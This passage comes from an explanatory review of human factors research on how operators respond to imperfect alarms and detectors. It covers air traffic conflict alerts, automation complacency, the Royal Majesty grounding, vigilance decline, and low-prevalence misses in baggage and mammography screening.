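Four of the five groups moved towards the best strategy. The fifth, with a PPV of 0.46, complied more often when it should have complied less, though at that PPV the two options are nearly equal. All the groups still checked far more often than they should have under the rule. However, Schuler estimated the points lost per check by comparing trials on which people chose to check with trials on which they did not. If weaker trackers checked more often, the true loss was smaller than this estimate. Checking would have been justified at a PPV of 0.18 if the loss was below 0.9 points, and at 0.46 if it was below about 2.3.

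Schuler also carried out a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, to see whether such behaviour holds across experiments. A search of publications from 1996 to mid-2021 yielded 20,485 unique records. Of these, 19 met the criteria, and their reference lists led to three more. In all 22 studies, people worked with an imperfect detector while doing another task. The slopes in the next table show how many percentage points a behaviour changed for each percentage-point increase in predictive value.

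| Behaviour | Predictor | Slope | Articles | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with an alarm without checking | PPV | 0.74 | 12 | 93 |
| Checking an alarm | PPV | −0.52 | 3 | 21 |
| Relying on silence without checking | NPV | 0.89 | 9 | 82 |
| Checking during silence | NPV | −0.90 | 2 | 20 |

When a detector's PPV is ten points higher, operators comply blindly about seven points more often and check about five points less often. Blind compliance becomes more common than checking at a PPV of about 70%. The slopes for blind compliance and blind reliance did not differ significantly. Checking seemed to depend more on the NPV than on the PPV, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08) and came from a handful of articles.

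The compliance slope is the best supported of the four, but it describes group averages. Compliance could rise by 0.74 points per point of PPV because people match probabilities, or equally because a growing proportion of people respond to every alarm, as happened in the plant simulation when nobody could check. A designer who wants to know how many operators will ignore an alarm completely needs individual data.

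### Air traffic controllers who act before the alert

Field data from air traffic control contradict a simple cry-wolf account, in which false alarms lead people to ignore later ones. A conflict alert warns a controller when software predicts that two aircraft on the radar display will soon come closer than the rules allow. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five American facilities. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course, how long the response took and whether the aircraft came closer than the rules allow.

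Wickens and colleagues found that 47% of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not answer true alerts less often or more slowly, which gives no sign that false alerts bred distrust. Losses of separation were no more common at those facilities. Controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert appeared.

In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) had already found similar behaviour in radio recordings. En-route controllers, who handle aircraft between airports, did not respond to 62% of conflict alerts. None of the unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the agency's term for a loss of separation, although the same response rate would look like a severe cry-wolf effect if counted as in a laboratory. When controllers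 at en-route and airport facilities responded to a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. About half of the aircraft in the en-route alerts had a special status, such as military flights that had arranged their manoeuvres in advance.

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information. This share can be higher than the 47% false alert rate because a true alert is still useless if the controller has already told one of the pilots to turn. An alert's value to the controller depends on what it adds to the radar picture, which the PPV does not measure.

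These studies don't rule out a cry-wolf effect under other conditions. Wickens and colleagues compared only five facilities, which might have differed in traffic or staffing as well as in false alerts. A false alert rate of 47% also means a PPV of 0.53, well above the 0.25 at which Getty and colleagues saw responses slow down. Some controllers have a much higher false alert rate. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts from 11 months in one West African airspace to be false.

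Rare failures are also hard to find in samples of this size. The Federal Aviation Administration commissioned its study after several incidents in which controllers apparently did not respond properly to alerts, but none of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the full sample involved an operational error. Allendoerfer and colleagues still warned that so many useless alerts might desensitise controllers and weaken their response to a real one.

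### What separates the laboratory from the control room

Controllers differ from most experimental participants in what they can see, how skilled they are and how serious a miss would be. Access to the underlying data probably explains much of the difference in how they respond to alarms. When Manzey and colleagues let students check the data, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared, even though the students had no professional training and risked only a few points. The effect returned when they had more to do. A controller in a very busy sector might therefore behave more like the students in the fourth experiment, but the field studies do not report responses by workload.

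People who can see the evidence for themselves may also find an alarm of little use. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed licensed drivers dashcam clips lasting one to five seconds and sounded a series of beeps to warn of hazards. Warnings did help in their first experiment, in which every clip contained a hazard and 46 drivers had to report which side it was on. The warning was absent from a fifth of the trials in the main block but was never false. A warning half a second before the hazard began made responses about 400 milliseconds faster than no warning, and accuracy fell by only about three percentage points. Even a warning a tenth of a second after the hazard began helped.

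The second experiment introduced false alarms. Only half the clips contained a hazard, and 48 new drivers first had to decide whether there was one. The warning had a PPV of 0.8 for one group and an uninformative 0.5 for the other. Neither group detected hazards faster or more accurately with the warning than without it. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were more than ten times as likely if the warning had no effect than if it had one, for both speed and accuracy.

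An 80% reliable warning helped in the first experiment but not in the second. False alarms may be one reason, but the tasks also differed. In the first experiment, drivers knew that a hazard was coming and could treat the beeps as a signal to respond. In the second, they had to judge whether there was a hazard at all, and they were already about 93% accurate, which left little room for improvement. Song and Wolfe suggest that warnings might be more useful when hazards are hard to see or drivers are distracted. They also cite simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with a warning despite false alarm rates above 20%.

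Skill also affects how operators respond. The students in the plant simulation began to investigate after a light came on, while experienced controllers had often predicted the conflict and acted on it before the alert. Experts who do this can safely ignore many alerts as long as their predictions are good. But an alert is most useful when the controller has overlooked a conflict, and that is also when a habit of dismissing alerts about known conflicts is most dangerous.

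The harm a miss can cause should also make professionals more responsive, since it lowers the PPV at which a response is worthwhile. A controller who ignores a true alert risks a collision, and the rules require controllers to "evaluate the reason for the alert without delay". Laboratory studies provide little evidence about stakes this high. Bliss found that more urgent alarms changed responses only modestly, but nobody in that experiment was in danger. Manzey and colleagues recommend clear orders to respond to every alarm, whatever its PPV, when operators cannot check whether alarms are true and a miss would be disastrous, because operators who decide for themselves will probably ignore some of the real ones.

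## What operators do when the alarm stays silent

A detector for rare events is silent most of the time, and the operator usually has other work to do. Silence normally means that nothing is wrong, but the detector may have missed an event or stopped working, and the operator can find out only by looking at the underlying data. Schuler's meta-analysis showed that people check less during silence when the NPV is higher, which makes them less likely to notice when a good detector fails.

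Researchers call insufficient checking complacency. Early aviation researchers defined it as a kind of self-satisfaction, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains it by attention. People attend to the tasks they must do by hand and neglect the one a machine seems to be handling. According to the review, complacency affects experts as well as novices, but only when they have several tasks at once, and simple practice does not remove it.

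### Monitoring with and without other work

The first careful search for complacency found little of it. *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) tested the kind of aid that the US Federal Aviation Administration planned to give its controllers. Forty university students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to spot any two at the same altitude on the same path. Half the students had the aid, an on-screen message that announced such pairs.

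The aid announced 22 of the 24 pairs. It missed one about 15 minutes into the session and another in the last 10 to 15 minutes. The researchers had told the students that the aid would miss a few pairs and that catching these was an important part of their job. Each missed pair stayed on the screen for 90 seconds.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Students who found the first pair | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
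| Average time to find it | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Students who found the last pair | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average time to find it | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

Students with the aid found almost as many of the missed pairs as students without it. They took twice as long to find the first one, mainly because a few were very slow. The gap had almost closed by the end of the session, mainly because the unaided students had slowed by about ten seconds, probably from fatigue. The aided students had hardly improved. With only 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference of 20 percentage points at the last failure.

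Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aided students to become increasingly dependent on the aid. They suggested that the students took their role as a backup seriously enough to stay attentive. Both groups rated their own effort and attentiveness similarly. However, watching the screen was the students' only task, so they had nothing else to turn to when the aid did part of it.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh added other tasks to monitoring in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). In two experiments, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, they had to keep a target centred by hand, manage fuel and monitor engine gauges for malfunctions, all at the same time. An automatic routine detected most of the malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the rest. The routine's reliability stayed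 constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

Participants whose automation had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose automation varied in reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. People who monitored the gauges without automation while doing the other two tasks caught more than 70% of malfunctions. In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and participants caught nearly all the failures whether or not the reliability varied.

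This result helps explain the earlier null result. Automation did not make people inattentive when monitoring was their only task, but they shifted their attention to other tasks when they had them. The constant condition included automation that was always poor, so high reliability alone can't explain the effect. Steady performance, good or bad, seems to have given participants less reason to keep looking.

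Automation can reduce the total number of misses even when the operator detects only 33% of the malfunctions it fails to handle. Suppose a routine handles 85% of malfunctions and its operator catches a third of the rest. Together they miss 10%, while a person working alone at the 70% rate would miss 30%. But the operator is much less effective as a backup than as the main monitor, so it is dangerous to count on them to catch most of the 15% that the routine misses.

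### When the automation fails only once

The automation in the 1993 experiment failed often enough for participants to learn that it could fail. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. People who were also doing other tasks were less likely to notice the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early. Some of this decline probably had nothing to do with automation, since attention to rare signals tends to fade over time.

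Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, asked 73 people to supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, one miss and one false alarm. 34% of participants correctly identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm. A false alarm draws attention because it gives the operator something to inspect, whereas a miss looks just like the correct silence before and after it. With only one example of each, though, this particular miss may also have been harder to recognise than the false alarm.

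Participants who noticed the failures came to trust the automation less. Those who did not notice them came to trust it more, because to them it seemed to be working faultlessly. Operators who estimate the NPV from experience can make the same mistake at work. If they rarely check and nobody tells them what they missed, they will overestimate it and have even less reason to check.

The "first-failure effect" is the finding that people respond worse to an automated system's first failure than to later ones, by which time they know it can fail. The slow responses to the first missed pair in Thackray and Touchstone's experiment fit this description, though the aided students were hardly faster the second time. The effect matters most for very reliable systems. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) mentions systems that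 fail once in ten million hours of use. Someone who operated one for 1,700 hours a year would see a failure about once in 5,900 years, so almost any failure an operator saw would be their first.

### Where people look and what they notice

Professional experience does not prevent complacency. In 1998, Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in pilots that had been found earlier in non-pilots. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots and controllers would share decisions about routes. An aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft improved performance and reduced workload when it was reliable. When it was imperfect, the controllers were worse at detecting a particular conflict than they were without it.

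Eye tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who detected it, which suggests why they missed it. Gouraud and colleagues cite this experiment and two others as evidence that people look at the raw information less often when they have automation than when they work by hand. Eye tracking also distinguishes operators who miss a failure because they never looked at the evidence from those who looked but did not recognise it, whereas a simple detection rate counts both as misses.

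Duley and colleagues (1997) found that participants missed failures of the automation even when the gauges were superimposed on the tracking display, where they were in view whenever participants followed the target. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, conclude from this and a similar experiment that complacency depends on how people allocate their attention as well as on where they look. An eye tracker can therefore show that an operator failed to look at a gauge, but not whether an operator who looked was really checking it.

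Gouraud and colleagues argue that some of the attention automation frees goes to mind wandering, meaning thoughts unrelated to the task, rather than to another task. They describe a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew the approach to an airport. Pilots' minds wandered more when the automation was doing more and they had no interaction with it. They tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight. Estimates of how much time people generally spend mind wandering range from 24% to 60%.

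This complicates the explanation based on competing tasks, because an operator with no other task can also become distracted. The near-perfect detection in the single-task experiment came from short sessions with frequent malfunctions, which are far more engaging than a quiet night shift. Gouraud and colleagues also leave open whether trust in the automation allows the mind to wander or a wandering mind makes people more willing to leave the automation unchecked.

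### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with about 1,500 people on board. Roughly an hour later, the cable to its satellite navigation antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the ship's heading and speed without correcting for wind or current. It signaled the change with a brief series of chirps and small letters on its display. Nobody responded, and the autopilot continued to steer by the estimated position. Some 34 hours after leaving port, the ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. Nobody was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

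The officers on watch regularly plotted the ship's position, but they took it from the receiver that was wrong. A second receiver, which used radio signals from shore, worked properly throughout. The officers did not compare the two, although doing so would have revealed the error. The autopilot had an alarm for disagreement between the satellite position and its own dead reckoning, but the alarm stayed silent because both positions now came from the same kind of estimate.

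On the last evening, the officers also had evidence from outside the ship. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar roughly where he expected one and took it for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but it marked a wreck. The second officer did not see the next buoy but reported that he had. Lookouts later reported lights that did not belong on the planned route, and then blue and white water ahead. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system in its finding of probable cause, along with poor design and inadequate training.

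The case shows that a crew can check a ship's position often without cross-checking it against an independent source. Each new plot showed the ship on its planned track because the autopilot's steering agreed with the receiver's estimate. Accident reports can't show how common such behaviour is, since investigators look for it after something has gone wrong. Gouraud and colleagues cite a NASA database in which 77% of the incidents where analysts suspected overreliance on automation involved a probable failure of vigilance. The database likewise does not show how often crews relied on automation as heavily without an incident.

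### Whether false alarms weaken reliance too

If compliance and reliance are independent, false alarms should make people less willing to act when an alarm sounds, and misses should make them less willing to trust its silence. Lowering the alarm's threshold would then reduce compliance but increase reliance. Operators who trust the silence have more attention for their other tasks, so experimenters often use performance on those tasks as an indirect measure of reliance.

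Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this prediction in 2007 with 32 students, who tracked a target while an aid helped them monitor a system for failures. An aid prone to misses seemed to affect only reliance, but one prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance and did more harm to overall performance. This may be because false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so they lower people's opinion of the aid as a whole.

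Two experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, published in the same year, favour false alarms over misses. Student pilots kept a cursor on a target while watching a display of nearby traffic for aircraft that would come within three miles. In the first experiment, 12 pilots had an aid with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and in the second, another 12 had an aid with a lower threshold. The table gives figures for the aids with a simple on-off alarm, but the pilots' figures are averages over all versions of the alarm.

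| | Balanced aid | Aid prone to false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per 80 aircraft | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms per 80 aircraft | 10 | 16 |
| d′ of the aid | 1.33 | 1.54 |
| d′ of the pilots using it | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Pilots' tracking error | 273.7 | 244.7 |

The pilots whose aid gave more false alarms were better at both tasks. Their lower tracking error fits the idea that they relied more on the silence and spent less time watching the traffic. The improvement in d′ is harder to explain because it is much larger than the difference between the aids. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave the pilots more time to see how a conflict developed, but acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the size of the benefit. A different group of pilots used each aid, in a separate experiment, so differences between the groups may also have contributed.

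The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Dixon and colleagues compared an aid prone to false alarms with one prone to misses, while Wickens and Colcombe compared an aid prone to false alarms with a balanced one. But even similar experiments have produced different results. Colcombe's doctoral dissertation, which reports four experiments with the same type of cockpit display, found that aids with higher false alarm rates led to poorer performance on the other task.

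The reason may be that a lower threshold has two opposite effects on an operator's other work. The operator needs to watch less while the alarm is silent, but each additional alarm interrupts that work. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, the lower threshold eliminated six misses and added six false alarms, so the first effect could easily outweigh the second. When events are rare, lowering the threshold adds many more false alarms for each miss it eliminates. In the earlier baggage example with 100 targets, lowering the threshold from a β of 10 to a β of 1 eliminates about 25 misses but adds about 8,500 false alarms, or about 340 for each miss avoided.

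Wickens and Colcombe advise caution about more extreme thresholds. About 70% of the alarms from their second aid were true, and they expect the cry-wolf effect to grow when most alarms are false. Their results support accepting some additional false alarms when events are fairly common, but do not show that reliance would be unharmed in a control room where nearly every alarm is false.

### How much checking is enough

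An operator can miss a failure without being complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that people monitoring several things must divide their attention, and do this best by looking rarely at those that rarely go wrong. Even an operator who followed the best possible schedule would miss some failures between looks. Moray and Inagaki therefore held that operators are complacent only if they check less often than the optimal rate, and too sceptical if they check more often.

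For separate cases such as bags, the calculation resembles the earlier rule for alarms. If a check always finds the target, checking a silent case is worthwhile when

cost of a check < (1 − NPV) × cost of a missed event

In the baggage example with 100 targets, checking every silent bag is worthwhile only if missing a target is at least 9,000 times as bad as having to check a bag. With 24,000 targets, missing one needs to be only about 30 times as bad.

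A continuous process requires a different calculation, because the operator must decide how often to look. Suppose a monitoring system fails f times an hour on average, each hour of an undetected failure costs L, and each check costs c. An operator who checks every T hours spends c/T an hour on checking. A failure goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, so undetected failures cost f × L × T/2 an hour. The total is lowest when

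T = √(2c / fL)

If a check costs 1 and an undetected failure costs 200 an hour, the best schedule depends on the failure rate as follows.

| Failure rate | Best time between checks | Average delay in noticing a failure | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 2 |
| One per 10,000 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours | 0.2 |

When the system becomes 100 times more reliable, the operator should check a tenth as often and will take ten times as long to notice a failure. The total cost still falls by 90%. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, an operator who checks this rarely has done nothing wrong, although an investigator who arrived after one of the rare failures would find that nobody had looked at the system for hours and might well call the operator complacent.

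How often the operator should check depends on the stakes. If an undetected failure of the more reliable system cost 20,000 an hour instead of 200, the operator should go back to checking every hour. The officers of the Royal Majesty therefore fail this standard. Comparing two receivers takes about a minute, and an error in position can destroy a ship, so no plausible estimate of the costs would justify 34 hours without a comparison.

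Most laboratory studies do not give participants the costs needed to calculate an optimal rate of checking. The 1993 experiment showed that people with constant automation detected fewer failures than people with variable automation, but it did not show that they checked too little given their other work. Later researchers have tried to set a standard without using costs. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, for example, listed the readings an operator would need to verify an automated diagnosis and counted how many of them people opened. This method measures checking directly, but it counts any incomplete check as complacency, even when a complete one would not be worth the time.

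### The dispute over the concept

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further in 2004 and called complacency a "folk model", meaning an everyday idea that researchers had adopted without making it scientific. They argued that definitions of complacency replace one label with another, such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, instead of breaking complacency into measurable parts. Investigators can use such a concept to explain almost any accident, and no evidence could prove it wrong. For example, they may say that a crew missed a failure because of complacency, when the only evidence of complacency is that the crew missed the failure.

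In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concepts of trust in automation, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's understanding of what is happening around them) against the same criticism. They cited many experiments in which researchers had measured these things through behaviour, physiology and ratings. They also argued that each is distinct from performance, so a researcher can measure it without first knowing whether the person succeeded.

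This defence works for complacency when researchers measure checking separately from its consequences. The eye-tracking study of controllers did this by recording where they looked, so it could have found no difference between those who caught the conflict and those who missed it. Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism still applies to an accident report that infers complacency from the accident. Merritt and colleagues likewise call it somewhat circular to say that complacency exists only when an error has occurred.

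Duley's experiment with superimposed gauges raises a problem for attention-based explanations of complacency. If people can look at a gauge without attending to it, where they look is an incomplete measure of complacency. But if the only evidence of their inattention is that they missed the failure, the explanation is circular again. Researchers would need some other evidence of attention, such as brain activity or people's answers when asked what the gauge had just shown.

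### What trust and questionnaires predict

Measurements only partly support the idea that complacency is simply the result of too much trust. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) pooled three experiments that measured three kinds of trust. People who trusted the automation's performance more, meaning how well it did its job, looked at the automated task less. The researchers found no such relationship for trust in its process (how it worked) or its purpose (what its designers intended it to do).

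Such a correlation does not show which came first. People may look less because they trust the automation, or trust it because they have not looked closely enough to see its mistakes. In Foroughi and colleagues' study, participants' trust rose when they overlooked failures, which illustrates the second possibility. An operator with too much to do may also leave a system unchecked without trusting it.

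Psychologists have also tried to identify people who are especially prone to complacency. The usual questionnaire dates from 1993 and mostly covers trust in particular devices, such as whether people feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Other items mention video recorders and library card catalogues. Merritt and colleagues report that many studies have found that scores correlate with measures such as task performance or error detection. However, the questionnaire's four categories are based on only 139 respondents, and later researchers have often ignored them and used a single total.

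Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new questions about workload and monitoring and gave them to 475 online workers. The answers formed two scales, one measuring how far people favoured using automation to reduce their workload and the other their attitudes to monitoring it. The respondents then read descriptions of busy situations with automated systems and said how often they would check each system. Only the monitoring scale was significantly related to how often they said they would check. Its correlation with complacency was −0.42, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation between people.

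The result concerns intentions, since nobody in the study monitored anything. People who say monitoring is important will probably also say they would do it, even if they wouldn't under pressure. An airline using the scale to select pilots would still need to test whether high scorers catch more failures in a simulator.

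## Why people miss targets that rarely appear

People miss rare events even when no machine is helping them. They detect fewer the longer they keep watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. Both effects can look like complacency, so researchers studying how a detector affects its operator have to account for them.

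### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrol missed more echoes late in a watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test using a plain clock face whose single pointer moved one step every second. A few times in each half-hour the pointer jumped two steps, and the observer had to press a key. Mackworth reported in 1948 that observers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour session and more than a quarter in each later half-hour, so most of the decline came early. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching came from this work.

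One explanation for the decline is underload, meaning that the task is so monotonous that attention drifts. The rival explanation is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited capacity for effort. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued for this view in 2008, pointing out that people rate vigilance tasks as demanding, feel more stressed afterwards, and show a fall in blood flow to the brain as their detection declines. Making the signal harder to recognise should help people stay attentive if the problem is boredom, but tire them faster if the problem is effort. Detection often declines faster when observers must compare each signal with one they remember, which supports the effort explanation. However, Gouraud and colleagues object that such theories do not explain why pilots' minds wander more when the automation does more of the flying. Both processes may contribute,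 and a remedy for one, such as extra work to relieve boredom, could make the other worse.

Airport rules limit how long screeners work without a break, to reduce the risk from long periods of screening. European regulations require a break of at least 10 minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, according to Huegli and colleagues. American screeners had a 30-minute limit when Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to test it, but the researchers could not establish where that limit came from.

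Mackworth's result may not transfer well to baggage screening. In classic vigilance experiments the signal lasts a second or two at most, so a brief lapse of attention is enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an X-ray or a mammogram stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. A screener whose mind wanders for a moment can still look again.

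### Fewer targets, more misses

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had untrained observers search simulated baggage images. The observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites later experiments that found the same effect with letters, road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

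The effect seems to depend on how often each target appears, as well as on how often any target appears. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, an article by the Association for Psychological Science, describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap.

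### A stricter threshold and a shorter search

The leading explanation is that people adjust two thresholds when targets are rare. They require more evidence before they call an object a target, and they give up searching sooner.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a prevalence of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. At low prevalence, people's threshold for reporting a target was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. Small studies found larger shifts than big ones, so the average may be too high, but Caruso and colleagues doubt that unpublished results could reverse the effect.

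*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that as prevalence falls, people look at fewer objects in each image and say "absent" sooner. An experiment that Schneier (2010) quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection* tested whether people speed up simply because they give the same answer hundreds of times. When 98% of the bags contained a target, false alarms rose, as a more lenient threshold would predict, but people did not speed up their very frequent "present" answers.

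Haste causes some misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people can get into the habit of pressing the "absent" key and press it before they register the target. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found in 2009 that people still often missed some types of rare target even when they could correct their last answer, which should catch such slips.

Attempts to reduce the effect by prolonging the search have also mostly failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review experiments that made people wait before answering or used an eye tracker to show them which areas they had not looked at. Neither method eliminated the effect. It disappeared when Taylor and colleagues asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. It returned when other researchers also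 asked whether the chosen item really was a target. Evidently, people could find the target and still decide that it wasn't one.

A stricter threshold can be the right choice. The formula for the best threshold also gives a stricter one when events are rare, unless a miss is much worse than a false alarm. A person who adjusts only for rarity will therefore do well in most everyday situations but will miss too many targets at a security checkpoint, where a miss can be that much worse.

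### Whether experts are immune

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists in their own clinic. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 breast-imaging specialists. This raised the prevalence of cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the specialists later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session.

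| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The specialists missed 15 cancers in the clinic, and all six laboratory readers found seven of those. The difference in false positives was not statistically significant.

A change of threshold does not fully explain these figures, which imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.4, readers who missed only 12% of cancers would have raised false alarms on about 42% of the normal cases instead of 27%. The readers may have searched longer in the laboratory, or read more carefully because they knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues consider greater motivation in the laboratory unlikely, since the clinic cases seemed to belong to real patients. The gap in d′ could also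 be partly chance, since there were 50 cases of each kind and the mix of readers differed between the two settings.

Caruso and colleagues found no sign that professionals shift their threshold less than novices. The shift was almost one standard deviation larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was no target. In one experiment on identifying cancerous blood cells, both experts and novices needed more evidence to call a cell cancerous when they received such feedback, and their thresholds did not shift reliably without it.

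Laboratory studies that give constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the effect for working screeners, who rarely learn what they missed. But the radiologists in the clinic didn't get feedback on each case either, and they still missed 30% of the cancers. Years of reading mostly healthy mammograms may have taught them to expect few cancers. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues pooled had targets in 2–5% of images, so there is little evidence about the much lower rates at real checkpoints.

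### What marks on an image change

A detector could help with both limits. It does not tire, and a mark that stays on the screen lets the operator examine a brief signal later. The mark can also direct the operator's eyes to an object that a hurried search would have skipped. The detector's effect on the threshold is harder to predict, because it divides the cases into two groups with different prevalence. In the earlier example with 100 targets in 100,000 bags, about one marked bag in 112 contains a target, compared with one unmarked bag in 9,000. If people adjust to these rates, they will be more willing to report a target in a marked bag, but they will search the unmarked bags, which contain all the targets the detector missed, even less thoroughly than they would have without a detector.

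Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested cueing on tired people. Thirty-six active-duty personnel trained in undersea threat detection stayed awake for more than 24 hours and searched sonar scans of the sea floor in four sessions. Each scan contained five objects of the main target type and five of two other types, which the operators also had to find. In three sessions, an aid drew a dashed circle around possible targets, and the operator accepted or rejected each one. The aid missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates the military does not disclose. The unaided session took place at 7 a.m. or 6 p.m. on the first day, when the operators were still alert.

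| | Unaided, alert | Aided, alert | Aided, after midnight | Aided, next morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| False alarm rate | 80.2% | 82.1% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Average time in minutes | 89 | 103 | 84 | 73 |

The false alarm rates look very high because Smith and colleagues counted a correct rejection only when the operator correctly identified an object of one of the other two target types or rejected a wrong circle. They did not count every harmless patch of sea floor.

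Hit rates stayed level through the night, as the researchers had predicted for people with an aid. But nobody worked unaided while tired, so the study can't show that the aid kept performance up. Practice may also have offset the operators' fatigue, since they became faster with each session. When they were alert, the aid made no measurable difference to hits or false alarms, perhaps partly because they rejected about 22% of its correct circles and accepted about 27% of its wrong ones.

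Fatigue did affect how well the operators judged their own work. By the last session, their confidence ratings were a less reliable guide to which detections were correct, mainly because they had become more confident in their false alarms. In real missions, these ratings help determine what the navy sends to investigate an object, so later decisions could get worse even if hit rates stay steady.

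Smith and colleagues did not vary how rare the targets were, so their results provide little evidence about the prevalence effect. In Evans and colleagues' study, the mammograms carried marks from computer-aided detection software, which highlights suspicious areas, and the specialists in the clinic still missed 30% of the cancers. The study had no comparison without marks, so the software may have prevented some misses, but it did not eliminate the effect.

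Recent studies suggest that people can miss rare targets either by dismissing an AI's correct marks or by trusting its wrong predictions. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), an AI system read mammograms first and marked possible cancers for a human second reader. The human readers missed 45 cancers, including 13 that the AI had correctly marked. A mark can draw a reader's attention to a lesion, but the reader still has to believe it is one. Cancers were far more common in the study than in ordinary screening, and readers who need stronger evidence to call something cancer might dismiss more of the AI's correct marks. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026), people judged whether two faces matched. Their performance fell steeply when the AI's prediction was wrong, including in experiments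 where mismatches were rare. Wrong answers had no consequences for these participants, so they had little reason to check the AI's predictions.

### Threat image projection

If people miss targets because they expect none, employers can add targets for them to find. Many countries require threat image projection, which inserts stored images of threats into X-rays of real bags. A screener who reports one learns immediately that it was fictional. This and other tests bring prevalence to 2% to 4%, so a screener encounters a target every 25 to 50 bags instead of perhaps never in a career.

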